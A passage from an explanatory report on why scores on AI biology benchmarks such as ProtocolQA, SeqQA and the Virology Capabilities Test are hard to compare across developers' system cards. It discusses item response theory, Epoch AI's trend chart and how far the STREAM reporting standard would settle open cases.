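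Mixing the two formats distorts the comparison further. Dividing o3's 59 percent by the virologists' 22.1 percent makes the model seem 2.7 times as good as the experts. This is an easy mistake, because 22.1 percent is the better-known human figure. Reed and colleagues also had to combine the formats when they added human scores to Google DeepMind's results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they said so in their caption. Google DeepMind had reported ProtocolQA, SeqQA, CloningScenarios and three other tests, and compared the model only with earlier Gemini models. With human scores added, Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead of the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly within the margin of error on the rest. The virology comparison favors the model, because the people took the harder version.

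### Comparing only the gains

A more cautious reader might compare only how much each company's models improved from one generation to the next, rather than the scores themselves. If a developer's prompt or grader adds ten points to every score, the difference between its models' scores stays the same.

They did not cancel out for o1 and o3. OpenAI's card shows no gain from o1 to o3, while SecureBio's test shows a gain of 9 points. Reed and colleagues think the easier format may have been saturated, so a better model had no room to score higher. A reader who relied on OpenAI's card would have concluded that models had stopped improving at virology troubleshooting.

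Gains also fail when a developer changes its setup between models, as the FigQA results for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 illustrated. But even with a fixed setup, a point is not worth the same everywhere on the scale. Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, makes this precise. In a common version, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

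Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the model has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly.

If a is 1, an older model with an ability of 2 and a newer one with an ability of 3 have a 95 and 98 percent chance of correctly answering an easy question with a difficulty of −1. On a harder question with a difficulty of 2.5, their chances are 38 and 62 percent. The same progress therefore raises the score by 3 points on a test of easy questions and by 24 points on a test of harder ones. So if one company's model gains 3 points on multiple-choice ProtocolQA and another's gains 10 on the free-text version, the smaller gain may represent more progress.

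*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND paper by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), applies item response theory to biology benchmarks. They found that many tasks no longer provide useful information, but that a group of harder tasks still separates the models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that, in theory, matter for real-world risk. A total score can hide these gains because the easy questions dilute them.

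This method is better than the three repairs, but it requires data on which questions each model got right, and developers publish only total scores for LAB-Bench. The tests must also share some questions or models so that their scales can be linked.

### Epoch AI's combined chart

Ho and Berg's review for Epoch AI includes a chart of how models' scores on biology tests have risen since early 2023. For several tests, it joins scores from system cards and outside studies into a single trend. The sources differ from line to line:

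| Test | Where the scores come from |
|---|---|
| CloningScenarios and ProtocolQA | Justen's study, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and FutureHouse's original paper |
| SeqQA and FigQA | The same Anthropic card and FutureHouse's original paper |
| WMDP biology | Justen's study, Google DeepMind's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and RAND's paper |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The paper that introduced the test |

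A line through these points shows a trend in ability only if each group would have given the same model about the same score. Ho and Berg avoided the most obvious problem by not using OpenAI's free-text scores for ProtocolQA. They also took all the virology scores from one paper. If they had used OpenAI's card for o1 and o3, both models would have appeared at 59 percent, well above the 43.8 percent that was then the best result on the harder version.

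The trend lines for SeqQA and FigQA are the least reliable because the tester changed along with the models. FutureHouse tested the 2024 models, and Anthropic tested its own 2025 models. If SeqQA scores rose from 50 to 80 percent, and Anthropic's setup produced scores 8 points higher than FutureHouse's would have, more than a quarter of the rise would come from the setup. The remaining 22 points would still be a large improvement, so there is little doubt that the trend is upward.

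The date when models overtook people is less certain. Justen, Anthropic and Concordia AI all found that models outscored the experts on CloningScenarios. For SeqQA, the chart relies on Anthropic's card, but several months later the best model in Concordia AI's results still scored 7.5 points below the experts. If the chart used Concordia AI's scores instead of Anthropic's, it would not show a model passing the experts on SeqQA until at least November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 came out.

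This kind of chart would be more reliable if both groups had tested at least one model on each line. The difference between that model's two results would give a rough estimate of how much the change of tester affected scores.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM in August 2025 as a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests in system cards, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the test's relevance to a threat, how it was built and graded, how the model was run, its results, the human baseline, and the conclusions drawn. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and none for the rest.

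Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit. To meet the minimum for the number of questions, the developer must state how many the model answered. If the developer used only part of a test, full credit also requires it to give the size of the original and explain how it chose the questions. To meet the minimum for format, the developer must say whether the answers were multiple choice, short answers or something else. Full credit requires it to disclose any unusual scoring, such as unequal weights, and justify any departure from the test designers' recommended method.

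If a language model graded free-text answers, the developer has to name the model, describe its instructions and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of human experts or another automatic grader. For full credit, the developer should also include an example of the grading prompt and a statistic showing how closely the grades agreed.

All of this has to be in the system card. A human score that appears only in the original benchmark paper gets no credit, because readers shouldn't have to assemble the evidence. Developers may leave out sensitive details if they show those details to an independent body that vouches for them. They should rarely need that exception for LAB-Bench, because its questions are public and harmless, though a company may want to keep some of its prompting methods secret for commercial reasons.

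When Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three cards from spring 2025, the LAB-Bench sections scored comparatively well. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to its free-text ProtocolQA test for o3, and Anthropic did so for 11 of the 23 that applied to its four subsets for Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind satisfied no more than five for any test of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Reed and colleagues praised OpenAI for explaining clearly that it had made ProtocolQA open-ended. But none of the three companies gave an example question or fully described how it had prompted and run its model.

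These counts involve judgment. Two people scored most of the tests separately and settled disagreements with a third, and the companies could object before publication. All three people had helped write the standard, and the cards came out before it existed, so the results are better read as a list of gaps than as a grade.

### How far STREAM would settle the open cases

The table applies the criteria to problems from the earlier sections, on the assumption that the developer earns full credit.

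| Open case | What STREAM would add | Would that settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| What Grok 4.6's pooled score consists of | The number of questions, how xAI chose them and any unequal weights | Partly, since no criterion requires a separate score for each subset |
| Why OpenAI's and xAI's free-text ProtocolQA scores differ so much | The changes from the original test, the grader and an example of its prompt | It would narrow the causes but not measure them |
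| Whether OpenAI's 54 percent is a consensus or an 80th percentile | Who the scientists were, how they were tested and which statistic OpenAI used | Probably |
| Whether the drop from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 was chance | The number of runs and a measure of uncertainty | Mostly |
| Which version of Claude Opus 4.5 produced its LAB-Bench scores | The version used for each test | Yes |
| Whether a model had memorized the questions | Nothing specific, as the checklist has no item on training data | No |

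STREAM works best when the missing fact is simple and the developer already knows it. McCaslin and colleagues designed it that way to avoid creating much extra work for safety teams. They also limited it to the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a poor test, describe it fully and get a perfect score.

If OpenAI and xAI both published their prompts and grading rules, readers would know how the tests differed but still couldn't compare the scores, because they wouldn't know how much the differences affected them. The companies could measure this by each running the same freely downloadable model under their own setup and publishing the result. If that model scored 40 percent with OpenAI's questions and grader and 75 percent with xAI's, most of the 43.5-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 would probably come from the setups.

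The correction would be rough, because a change of setup doesn't affect every model equally. o1's score fell 24 points in the harder virology format, while o3's fell 15. An error as large as that difference, about 9 points, would matter little for the gap between OpenAI and xAI on ProtocolQA. But it would be too large to allow a ranking of Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5, whose pooled scores differ by less than 5 points.
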